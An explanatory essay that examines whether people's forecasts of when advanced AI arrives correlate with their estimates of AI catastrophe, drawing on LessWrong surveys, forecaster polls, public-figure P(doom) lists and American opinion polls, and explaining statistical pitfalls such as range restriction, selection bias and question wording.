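Members of the forum LessWrong have surveyed its users, with interruptions, since 2009. Respondents estimate the year when the singularity will occur, meaning, roughly, a runaway acceleration of technology that most members expect AI to drive. They also estimate the probability that humanity will reach 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people. *2022 Survey Results* reports the answers for 2022, and the organiser also published those for 2023.

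| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 186 | 558 |
| Median singularity year | 2042.5 | 2040 |
| Middle half of singularity years | 2035–2060 | 2033–2060 |
| Median chance of reaching 2100 without such a catastrophe | 70% | 65% |
| People who gave a singularity year | 135 | 397 |
| People who answered the catastrophe question | 161 | 493 |
| Fewest who can have answered both | 110 | 332 |
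| Range of *r* from chance, for that many people | ±0.19 | ±0.11 |

The organisers summarised the two questions separately, but they released most of the individual answers, so an analyst could calculate the correlation between them. The 2023 data would be enough to detect a correlation unless it was weak.

The questionnaire labels the catastrophe question "P(Global Catastrophic Risk)", but the question asks for the probability of avoiding a catastrophe. A respondent who thinks a catastrophe is 10% likely should answer 90%, but might type 10% after reading only the label. If a fifth of respondents made this mistake, any measured correlation with another answer would be about 60% of its true size. The organiser of the 2023 survey noticed the contradiction, and a respondent asked for a version without the double negative.

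The question also covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and every other cause, so answers reflect people's views of the century's risks more than their views of AI. Because the question has a deadline, an earlier AI arrival leaves more time for a catastrophe to count, which would produce some correlation by itself.

Outliers make rank correlations essential here. In 2022, the mean singularity year was 9476, with a standard deviation of more than 86,000 years, because a few people gave years in the very distant future. After the organiser removed three answers, the mean was 2059. A rank correlation would still leave out people who gave no year, some of whom probably left the question blank because they don't expect a singularity.

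Joke answers are a smaller problem. In 2023, the organiser asked how likely it was that Barack Obama was secretly a hippopotamus, and two of 513 respondents said they were almost certain of it. An analyst could drop those two and see whether the result changes.

LessWrong's largest survey, in 2016, had 3,083 respondents, but its data would be harder to use. In the version that the organiser of the 2023 survey used, the probability questions are numbered but not named, so he had to assume they were in the same order as in earlier years.

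The blog Astral Codex Ten has a larger readership and overlaps heavily with LessWrong. Of the people who took the 2022 LessWrong survey, 48% had also taken the blog's 2022 survey, so similar results from the two would not be independent confirmation. *ACX Survey Results 2024* (2024) had 5,981 respondents and *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) had 5,975, of whom about 5,500 each year agreed to share their answers publicly. The 2025 post discusses subjects such as politics, crime and long COVID, but not AI arrival dates or AI risk. With 5,500 respondents, a questionnaire that covered both AI topics could detect a correlation as small as 0.03.

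In a set of online polls of effective altruists, the median date for AGI was 2035 and the median probability that AI would cause mass loss of life was 15%. Only 12 people gave that probability, and between five and seven answered some of the other questions, which is too few to measure how the answers correlate.

The organiser of the polls matched each person's AGI date with the year in which the same person expected severe disruption, such as mass unemployment, protests or explosive growth. The expected gap between AGI and disruption was about three years when calculated from these matched answers, but only about one year when calculated from the group medians. Subtracting one published median from another can therefore give an estimate of expected takeoff speed that is wrong by a factor of three.

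### Did people with early dates forecast better?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The website AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Of the respondents, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less.

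These forecasters answered the same kind of question about HLMI as the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, but gave much earlier dates. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. The closest figures from the 2023 survey of researchers were a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and 38% of respondents giving a similar chance to such outcomes.

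As in the 2022 tournament, the group that forecasts earlier dates is also more worried, but recruitment could have created the gap. The survey tracks a scenario in which AI automates AI research, capabilities surge and serious danger follows. People who already accept the whole scenario are probably more likely to read the newsletter and fill in the form.

Epoch AI compared how well the forecasters who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later had predicted scores on five benchmarks related to AI research. Those who expected it by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores. Their accuracy averaged −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the others, on a scale where higher is better. The difference is tiny given that individual results ranged from about −6 to 2, and chance alone would produce one at least as large 39% of the time.

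One reason for the tie is that forecasting faster progress helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others. The median forecast was too high for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 80.9% actual), too low for the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench (62% forecast, 82% actual), and almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual).

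Epoch AI also points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still forecast a late date for HLMI, because they doubt that the scores are good evidence of AI's ability to replace human workers. Two people could agree about every score for 2026 but disagree by decades about HLMI, and a one-year accuracy test could not distinguish between them.

Epoch AI's review does not show whether the two camps differed on risk, and the totals set only loose limits. If half the sample expected HLMI by 2030 and three quarters gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, then between half and all of the 2030 camp gave more than 10%, and the same range applies to the later camp. With about 210 people in each camp, a gap of more than about 8 percentage points between them would be hard to attribute to chance.

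Although the forecasters gave unusually early dates and high risk estimates, they underestimated some near-term developments. They put a 30% chance on OpenAI raising its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, which it did. They also expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They overestimated the share of Americans who would call technology the country's most important problem, forecasting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

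### Why a narrow group can hide a real link

When nearly everyone in a poll expects HLMI soon, the correlation between expected arrival dates and risk estimates can be close to zero even if the two are linked, an effect called range restriction. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate had the opposite problem, because selecting participants from two extremes inflated the correlations.

Suppose that, in the whole population, each extra year before HLMI lowers a person's risk estimate by 0.4 percentage points on average. Other beliefs scatter the estimates around that line with a standard deviation of 14 points. If people's dates have a standard deviation of 20 years, then differences in dates produce a spread of 0.4 × 20 = 8 points in risk, and the size of the correlation is

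8 / √(8² + 14²) ≈ 0.50

If a community's forecast dates had a standard deviation of only 4 years, each year would still change the risk estimate by 0.4 points, but differences in dates would produce a spread of just 1.6 points in those estimates. The other disagreements would be as large as before, so the correlation would fall to 0.11. The table shows the correlation that the same underlying link would produce in groups with different spreads of dates, and about how many people a poll would need before that correlation exceeded what chance usually produces.

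| Standard deviation of dates | Correlation | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.50 | 16 |
| 8 years | 0.22 | 77 |
| 4 years | 0.11 | 300 |
| 2 years | 0.06 | 1,180 |

The forecasters in the AI Digest survey probably belong near the second row. If half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, a bell curve through those two points has a standard deviation of about 8 years. A correlation of 0.22 would be easy to detect with 421 people, though Bensinger's 44 respondents would have been too few. A reader who compared 0.22 with 0.50 in a broader survey might wrongly conclude that the AI Digest forecasters see a weaker link between arrival dates and danger.

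In five consecutive LessWrong surveys, a quarter of respondents put the singularity in 2150 or later. By 2022, a quarter put it in 2060 or later. If the correlation between forecasts of dates and of catastrophe were weaker in 2022 than in 2012, the most likely reason would be that members disagreed less about dates.

An analyst can partly avoid the problem by reporting the slope, in this example 0.4 points of risk per year, instead of the correlation. If a poll recruits people because they expect HLMI soon, the slope should stay about the same and only become less precise. But if it recruits people because they are worried, the slope shrinks too. The few people with late dates who join such a poll will be unusually worried, so the poll will overstate the risk that people with late dates usually see. Newsletters about AI forecasting probably attract readers for both reasons.

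Combining a community poll with a survey of the wider field would restore the range of forecasts that the poll lacks. The AI Digest survey is a good candidate because it used the same definition of HLMI as the AI Impacts surveys and included a similar question about extremely bad outcomes. The analyst would have to estimate the slope within each group, as with the two sides of the 2023 debate.

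## Lists of public statements by well-known people

Several public lists collect what named people have said about AI in interviews, podcasts and social media posts. A reader can use the names to match a person's expected AGI date with their P(doom), then calculate the correlation across people by hand. The result depends heavily on who appears in the lists and, for some people, on which of their statements the reader picks.

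### Who compiles the lists

PauseAI, which campaigns to stop AI companies from "gambling" with the future, publishes a *List of p(doom) values* that ends with an invitation to join the group. The list ranks 22 people, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at the top to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who worked at Meta, at the bottom. The ranking also includes four group averages, one of which is the mean from Bensinger's 44 safety researchers, and comparisons such as Russian roulette and a gunshot wound to the chest. PauseAI warns that people define "doom" differently and often give no time limit.

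Volunteers maintain a longer list in an online encyclopaedia. In autumn 2026 it had 39 people, including company heads, philosophers, journalists and a live streamer. A person needs some public standing and a quotable figure to be listed, even if the figure is only "above zero". Of the 30 entries with a date, 14 are from 2024 or earlier. The entry for Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gives 5–50% and the date May 2025, but he gave the figure in a 2011 interview, and May 2025 is when an editor looked it up.

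A third list, Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, accompanies an academic book. It groups people by whether they think outside controls on AI are enough, and flags those who lead or co-founded companies that build frontier systems. The grouping is close to a measure of how hard people think alignment is. However, the compilers had seen each person's P(doom) when they assigned the groups, so a correlation between group and P(doom) would be only weak evidence that the two beliefs are related.

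Lists of AGI dates vary in how they were compiled. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* began as 95 public predictions gathered by two people MIRI had commissioned. AI Impacts added some it knew of and removed duplicates, survey averages and predictions about other kinds of AI, which left 65. In *AGI/Singularity*, Dilmegani analyses 9,800 predictions and reports that entrepreneurs expect AGI within a few years, while surveyed researchers expect it in the 2040s. The forum member jessicata hand-picked the entries in *2025 in AI predictions*, and a chatbot produced the table in *AGI Predicted Dates* when asked for experts' dates. An analyst who wants both an AGI date and a catastrophe forecast from the same person usually has to combine two lists.

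### Eight people with both figures

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) lists AGI dates for seven prominent people, all of whom also appear in the encyclopaedia's list. The paper cites vague sources for these dates, such as "Interviews (2025)". An eighth person, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20% in 2023, based partly on a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade.

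The table ranks the eight people by date, earliest first, and by risk, highest first. Where someone gave a range, the rank uses its midpoint. People with equal values share a rank.

| Person | AGI date | P(doom) | Year of P(doom) | Rank by date | Rank by risk | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2026–2027 | 10–25% | 2025 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | 2027 | 70–80% | 2025 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
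| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2027–2029 | Above 0% | 2025 | 3 | 6.5 | 12.25 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, University of Toronto | 2028–2030 | 10–20% | 2024 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 2029 | 10–30% | Undated | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2030–2035 | Above 0% | 2024 | 6 | 6.5 | 0.25 |
| Yoshua Bengio, Mila | 2033 | 20% | 2023 | 7 | 2.5 | 20.25 |
| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta | 2040–2050 or later | Below 0.01% | 2024 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

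Spearman's rank correlation needs only the sum of the last column, which is 47, and the number of people, *n*:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 47 / (8 × 63) = 0.44

This formula is slightly off when people share ranks. Applying the ordinary correlation formula to the ranks instead gives 0.43. People who gave earlier dates therefore tend to give higher risks, but with eight people, chance alone can produce a correlation of about 0.7 in either direction.

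Altman and Hassabis need a judgement call, because "above zero" could mean almost anything. The table assumes that they meant less than anyone who gave a substantial number. Leaving them out gives the same correlation. Other choices matter more:

| Change to the table | People | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0.43 |
| Leave out Altman and Hassabis | 6 | 0.43 |
| Use Hinton's higher figure, above 50% | 8 | 0.41 |
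| Use Amodei's latest figure, 25% | 8 | 0.66 |
| Leave out Kokotajlo | 7 | 0.25 |
| Leave out LeCun | 7 | 0.14 |
| Leave out Kokotajlo and LeCun | 6 | −0.22 |

Without Kokotajlo and LeCun, the most and least worried of the eight, the correlation changes sign. The other six don't support the idea that people who expect AGI sooner are more worried, though six people would hardly be enough to show it. If Amodei counts as 25%, the same six have a correlation of +0.22, so the sign depends on how an analyst reads one person's range.

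The two P(doom) lists also order the people in the middle differently. Of these four, PauseAI ranks Hinton first, followed by Bengio, Amodei and Musk, while the midpoints in the encyclopaedia's list put Musk and Bengio level at the top, then Amodei, then Hinton.

### People who break the pattern

Altman has the third-earliest date in the table, but he has said only that the risk is above zero and big enough to take seriously. Bengio has the second-latest date and ties for the second-highest risk. His date may be outdated, because he has since said that AI may arrive in just a few years, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

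Bengio's 20% is the risk by a particular date, so it already includes his doubts about when human-level AI will arrive, and an earlier arrival date would have raised it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, gives more than 95%, but he isn't in the table because El Louadi and Ben Romdhane list no date for him. They also list no date for Yampolskiy, who gives 99.9% or more, or for the physicist Max Tegmark, who gives more than 90%. Yudkowsky argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die, an argument that applies equally to 2028 and 2060. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an If Anyone Builds It page for the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, raises concerns about assigning a "p(doom)" at all.

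An analyst can't include these people in a rank correlation without guessing their dates. Giving them all early dates, on the assumption that worried people expect AGI soon, would assume the correlation the analyst is trying to measure.

### What a time limit does to a figure

In September 2026, several researchers gave new risk figures with very different time frames. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, replied that he put the risk at more than 10% within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?* (2026).

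Marcus Williams, who works on safety oversight at OpenAI, wrote that human extinction within a few years seemed very likely unless governments regulated AI or AI labs agreed to slow down. When asked for a percentage, he said 70% within three years, according to Aaj Tak's *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?*, a Hindi news report. He added that regulation or a slowdown was still quite possible.

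Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, without a deadline, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Neel Nanda of DeepMind gave at least 10%, also without a deadline, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

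Anyone who gives a probability of an AI disaster by a certain date must think that AI capable of causing it is at least that likely to exist by then. The last column of the table shows this minimum.

| Speaker | Figure | Deadline | Minimum chance of dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | More than 10% | Ten years | More than 10% by 2036 |
| Williams | 70%, without regulation or a slowdown | Three years | 70% by 2029, on the same condition |
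| Irving | About 50% | None | About 50%, at any date |
| Nanda | At least 10% | None | At least 10%, at any date |

Williams is therefore predicting a short timeline as well as a high risk. A correlation between three-year figures like his and AGI dates would partly follow from how the risk is defined, as with any risk estimate that has a deadline.

A list without the deadlines would also rank these people unreliably. It would put Williams above Irving and Irving above Hubinger, but Hubinger's estimate of the risk over all time could be anything above 10%, including more than Irving's 50%. Williams's overall estimate could be lower than Irving's. It would be 40% if he saw an even chance of regulation or a slowdown and thought that either would cut the risk to 10%.

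Irving's 50% is less precise than it looks. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language news report, quotes him as saying that he had long put the risk at "10–90%" and then decided that the honest thing was to take the middle. He also said that the danger comes mostly from actions in the next few years to a decade, so he seems to be worried about the near future, which a list with only his name and "50%" would not show.

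Deadlines can also change as people repeat a figure. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives the period for Hubinger's estimate as "within the next decade" in the article and "this decade" in the summary above it. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combines Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's deadline and attributes the combined claim to a whistleblower at Anthropic. If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030.

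An earlier version of PauseAI's list noted that Hinton's figure covered the next 20 years and that Christiano's 50% was a cumulative risk once human-level AI is reached. A later version omits both notes.

Christiano's old entry in the encyclopaedia's list can mislead. It shows his 2023 estimate of about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He also gave about a 20% chance of human extinction that year. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he put "maybe 20 percent" on AI misalignment leaving people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally within a year. Replacing the 50% with 20% would make him look less worried, although a 20% risk in a single year is a far more urgent warning.

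### Why the lists overstate the link

The people in the lists are not typical of AI researchers. If each range is counted as its midpoint, the median P(doom) in the encyclopaedia's list is 20%, compared with 5% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey and 10% in the 2024 one. A third of the people on the list give 50% or more, while only about a quarter of researchers in the 2024 survey gave 25% or more.

Some of the estimates seem designed to be quoted. The software engineer Grady Booch compared the risk to the chance that all the oxygen in his room would move into one corner, and Yampolskiy has given 99.999999%. Researchers who put the risk between 2% and 10% have little reason to post their estimates, and journalists have little reason to repeat them.

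Leaving out people with moderate views can inflate a correlation, as it did in the 2023 debate. Suppose predicted AI arrival dates and worry about AI both follow bell curves across a field, with a correlation of 0.20. If journalists quoted only the most worried tenth and the least worried tenth, the correlation among those quoted would be about 0.35.

Many sceptics also give no number. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls the worries "made up", according to *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026). *Will AI kill us all*, by the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), calls predictions that AGI will soon kill everyone irresponsible but offers no estimate. Huang's absence from the lists may matter more, because Nvidia makes its money from the growth of AI. If he expects rapid progress, an entry for him would combine an early date with a very low risk and weaken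 the link between early dates and high risk.

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives a reason early dates and worry appear together in public statements. People who expect human-level AI within a decade have more reason to worry than those who expect it in a century, so they talk about it more, and publishers prefer alarming claims. People who expect AI soon but feel calm about it have less reason to speak.

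The people who compile these lists can add their own bias. AI Impacts describes a bet in which Mitchell Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 and Ray Kurzweil predicted that one would. The original MIRI dataset included only Kurzweil's prediction. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the median dates in the surveys were later by very roughly a decade or less.

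Selection could also hide a link between early dates and high risk estimates, as it could in the AI Impacts surveys, if either one were enough to get someone quoted. This probably happens too, since Altman and Musk would be quoted whatever they said. But the absence of moderates and calm optimists seems to matter more for P(doom) lists, which include people only if they have given a risk estimate.

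The speakers also influence each other, so a list of eight names contains fewer than eight independent estimates. In 2024 Hinton said that his own impression of the risk was above 50%, but that he lowered it to 10–20% after taking other people's views into account. In September 2026 a BBC interviewer asked him about Hubinger's figure of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. According to International Business Times Australia, Hinton called it "not an unreasonable estimate" and said that nobody knew how to estimate it. A compiler could record this as a second expert giving the same figure.

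Dates spread in the same way. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* includes a 2016 remark by Bill Gates that human-level AI would take at least five times as long as Kurzweil says, which gives a date only when combined with Kurzweil's forecast.

Co-authors are an even clearer case. Kokotajlo wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with four others, including the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecaster Eli Lifland. PauseAI ranks Alexander and Lifland below Kokotajlo and above everyone else in the table who appears on its list. Adding both to the table with the scenario's date of 2027 would raise the correlation from 0.43 to 0.59. The increase would come from counting one document three times, and 2027 may not be the year by which each author gives AGI a 50% chance.

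### How economists have used the figures

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) say that individual P(doom) estimates typically refer to extinction within the 21st century. They distinguish these from the probability of extinction once transformative AI has arrived, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The lists don't fit the first definition well, because many entries have no time limit and some cover outcomes that people would survive.

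Growiec and Prettner also cite five arrival dates, from 2027 to 2047, but they take these from scenarios, models and surveys and don't pair them with anyone's P(doom). The lack of paired estimates matters little for their main result, that the planner would pay a great deal to avoid extinction even if the risk were low. They cite the much higher risk estimates of writers including Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky as a sign that their own results are conservative. The main result can change if there is no upper limit on how much each person can benefit from growth, because a very rich future could then outweigh the chance of extinction.

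The link between dates and risk would matter more for deciding when to spend the money. Suppose a planner equally trusts two forecasters, one who expects transformative AI in 2027 with a 50% risk of extinction and one who expects it in 2047 with a 5% risk. About 91% of the total risk then comes from the 2027 forecast, so most of the safety work would have to be done almost immediately. If the two risks were swapped, the average date and average risk would stay the same, but 91% of the risk would come from the 2047 forecast, and the planner would have twenty more years to prepare for it.

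## Surveys of the general public

In most surveys, the public expects advanced AI earlier than experts do. Whether the public also seems more worried than experts depends largely on the question. In spring 2023, the share of Americans who seemed to take extinction from AI seriously ranged from 4% to 46% across poll questions. The closest thing to a measured link between expectations and worry comes from one American poll, which asked whether AI would surpass people but not when.

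### Early dates from the public

The Sentience Institute, which studies how people view the possible minds of AI systems, began its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey in 2021. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) report on one wave from 2021 and two from 2023, with 3,500 American respondents in all. In 2023, 1,099 people answered questions about both arrival and extinction. The median forecasts were two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. In the same survey, 47.9% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 51.5% were concerned that it might end the human race.

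Anthis and colleagues report the forecasts and the worries separately in their main text, with no statistic linking them. The totals are consistent with almost any relationship between the two. Half of the respondents expected human-level AI within about five years, and the 47.9% who thought extinction likely could all be in that half or all in the other. With 1,099 people, chance alone would rarely produce a correlation stronger than 0.06, so an analyst with the individual answers could determine whether the two are related.

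The medians are also a poor guide to takeoff speed. Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* treats them as a sequence, in which AI first becomes general and further advances follow shortly afterwards. But subtracting one median from another is unreliable, as in the polls of effective altruists. Here it would leave no time between human-level AI and superintelligence, because both medians are five years, a convenient round number.

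Five years from 2023 is 2028, 19 years before the combined HLMI date of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed that year. The gap was larger in older data. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* combined Americans' forecasts with the method AI Impacts had used for its 2016 survey, and the 50% date was 2026 for the public and 2061 for the researchers. The polling company Public First found that 55% of Americans expected AI to reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, almost the same as the 56% a year earlier.

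The gap between the public's and researchers' forecasts can disappear when both groups answer the same question at the same time. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compares forecasts from 838 American adults and 582 AI researchers of when AI will have subjective experience, which is a different milestone from AGI. Both groups' median year for a 50% chance was 2050. However, the public's forecasts depended on the question format. Adults asked for the probability by a given year had a median of 60% for 2100, while those asked for the year matching a given probability reached 90% by 2075.

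*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports that Swedes tended to consider transformative AI developments unlikely, and that their expectations matched neither those of people who predict catastrophe nor those of AI enthusiasts. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the American public expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks later than the experts did and gave the smaller harm event a lower probability, so the group that expected slower progress also considered that harm less likely.

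### The one measured link

In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) describe a poll that Rethink Priorities ran on 14 April 2023. They adjusted the answers of 2,444 people from an online panel to match the US adult population. Respondents rated how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people, and how likely it was to cause human extinction within 10 and within 50 years. They separately reported how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects.

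Elsey and Moss used a regression to predict worry from these beliefs and from whether people expected AI to do more good or more harm. It estimated the association between each belief and worry, holding constant the other beliefs and characteristics such as age, sex, income and politics. Expecting more harm than good had the strongest association with worry, followed by belief in extinction within 50 years and then belief that AI would surpass human intelligence. They rank the associations in the text without giving coefficients, but charts show the sizes.

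This ranking probably understates the importance of beliefs about AI's progress. Someone may come to believe that AI will surpass people, conclude that extinction is more likely, and start to worry as a result. In a model that holds the extinction answer constant, this worry counts only as an effect of the belief in extinction. Elsey and Moss also calculated simple rank correlations between all the answers, which are more comparable to the correlations an analyst might calculate from expert surveys.

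Many people expect very capable AI without much fear. An estimated 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, while 22% thought extinction within 50 years at least moderately likely. The totals imply that at least 45% of adults expected smarter AI but thought extinction no more than slightly likely, and that at least 39% expected smarter AI but worried only a little or not at all.

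Differences between groups give mixed evidence that people who expect powerful AI also expect disaster. Older people were more doubtful than younger people that AI would surpass human intelligence and less likely to see any chance of extinction, which fits such a link. But the oldest group was also the most supportive of a pause in AI research. Women were more sceptical than men that AI would surpass people, yet they expected more harm from it and were more willing to pause.

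### "How likely", "how worried" and what comes to mind

Several pollsters asked Americans about extinction from AI in spring 2023, so changes in the news can hardly explain why their results differ. The polling company YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, used an open question that asked roughly 300 people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. The table compares the answers, including a YouGov result on likelihood that Elsey and Moss cite.

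| Question to American adults, spring 2023 | Share |
|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% |
| Extinction from AI very or somewhat likely, no deadline (YouGov) | 44% |
| Worry a fair amount or more about AI in daily life (Elsey and Moss) | 28% |
| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years (Elsey and Moss) | 22% |
| Name AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | 12% |
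| Extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years (Elsey and Moss) | 9% |
| Choose AI from a list as the single likeliest cause of extinction (Elsey and Moss) | 4% |

Elsey and Moss point out that people who say they are "concerned" about extinction could mean at least three things: that it is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could honestly call themselves very concerned. They therefore measured worry and likelihood separately. They suggest that an everyday harm such as losing a job may be easier to imagine than extinction, and so may cause more worry even among people who believe extinction could happen.

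The open question gives a low figure partly because it measures what people think of first. Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share naming AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12%, then 15%, and most recently 24%. Its author calls the method rough and doubts that the 24% means much on its own. A reader objected that someone may know the arguments about AI and still think three other dangers are more likely.

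The organisation also asked people for a probability of extinction, and many who didn't see AI as an existential risk at all still gave one, sometimes a high one. This is a serious problem for correlating the public's probabilities with its forecasts of when AI will arrive. Rethink Priorities found that Americans' most common estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. A large group considers the danger tiny, and another large group gives numbers that few AI researchers would. Some of those high numbers may come from people who have no real opinion.

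### More than half expect AI to destroy humanity

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 American adults from 23 to 27 October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. Respondents rated how likely five predictions were to come true "at some point in the future".

| Prediction about AI | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% |
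| Will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% |
| Will help solve problems such as cancer and climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% |
| Will become too advanced for humans to control | 25% | 38% | 63% |
| Will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% |

The 53% figure probably doesn't mean that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity. At least 24% of respondents must have thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence and also likely that it would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. These answers are hard to reconcile unless respondents took "somewhat likely" to mean something like "possible". Only 47% expected AI's effect on humanity as a whole to be mostly negative, so at least about 6% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity without calling its effect mostly negative.

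The list of predictions also offered no "not sure" option. When the same people were asked about AI's effect on humanity, 13% were not sure. If a similar share had no opinion about whether AI would destroy humanity, and split evenly between "likely" and "unlikely", only about 47% actually thought it likely.

YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Since AI is a technology, this figure should be at least as high as the figure for AI alone. But about 14% gave no opinion, and among those who gave one, the share was about 48%. The lack of a no-opinion option in the other poll may therefore explain more than half of the gap between the two.

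The five predictions have no dates, and the totals don't show whether the people who expect AI to match human abilities also expect destruction. An analyst with the individual answers would also need to check whether some respondents call everything likely. Between 53% and 64% of respondents called each prediction likely, including one optimistic prediction and two frightening ones. If people who expect AI to do any intellectual task also say that it will never surpass human intelligence, much of the correlation between expecting capable AI and fearing it may come from a habit of agreeing.

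### Why dates are a poor guide to the public's worry

Earlier arrival dates can't fully explain why Americans give a higher probability of extinction than AI researchers. Americans do expect AI sooner, but their median probability of extinction is about 15%, compared with 5% for the general wording in the 2023 researcher survey. As in the comparison between regions, greater confidence that HLMI will arrive could at most double the researchers' estimate, and the public's median is three times as high. Extra years of exposure to AI might add something, but earlier dates also don't explain why the public's most common answer is only one fifth of the researchers' median.

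Different ideas of AGI account for part of the confusion. The Sentience Institute's respondents expected AGI three years before human-level AI, although many researchers use the two terms for nearly the same thing. A person who thinks AGI means a very good chatbot can expect it in two years and see no reason for alarm. If the sample mixes such people with others who imagine machines that run the economy, the correlation between expected dates and worry will mostly reflect differences in what they mean by AGI.

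Verbal scales cause a separate problem, because nobody knows which probability a respondent has in mind. In 2023, 44% of Americans called extinction from AI very or somewhat likely, while 47% of researchers who answered the general wording gave it a probability of at least 10%. The public and the researchers were about equally worried if "somewhat likely" starts at about 10%, but the public was far more worried if it starts at 50%.

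General pessimism may matter more than any forecast about AI. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 59% said that the country was on the wrong track and 56% that the economy was getting worse. Pessimistic people may expect the worst of AI too, whenever they think it will arrive. Elsey and Moss found a strong association between worry and expected harm, which fits this explanation, although they note that the harm question may simply capture every kind of concern about AI. In YouGov's 2023 polling, at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more people than AI did, so concern about AI may be part of a broader worry.

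Questions about harm are also sensitive to wording. Quinnipiac (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while Gallup (2026) found that 39% thought it did more harm than good overall. Gallup's respondents could answer that the harm and good were equal, and 52% did. Quinnipiac also found that 51% thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. This question measures surprise rather than timelines, since someone who has moved their date for AGI from 2100 to 2070 would give the same answer as someone who has moved it from 2040 to 2028.

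When people explain why they are not worried about AI, few mention timing. Rethink Priorities surveyed Americans about the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and asked those who disagreed why. *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* reports that 23% of them rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, while only 7.9% thought that AI was not yet a threat but might become one. Most of those who disagreed would presumably not change their minds if they came to expect AGI ten years sooner.

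Many people have also given the subject little thought. Elsey and Moss estimate that 72% of adults worried about AI only a little or not at all, and they suspect that some answers are "pseudo-opinions", formed only because a pollster asked. In the October 2025 poll, 42% had never used an AI chatbot. If a quarter of respondents answered at random on both dates and risk, the measured correlation would be about three quarters of the real one.

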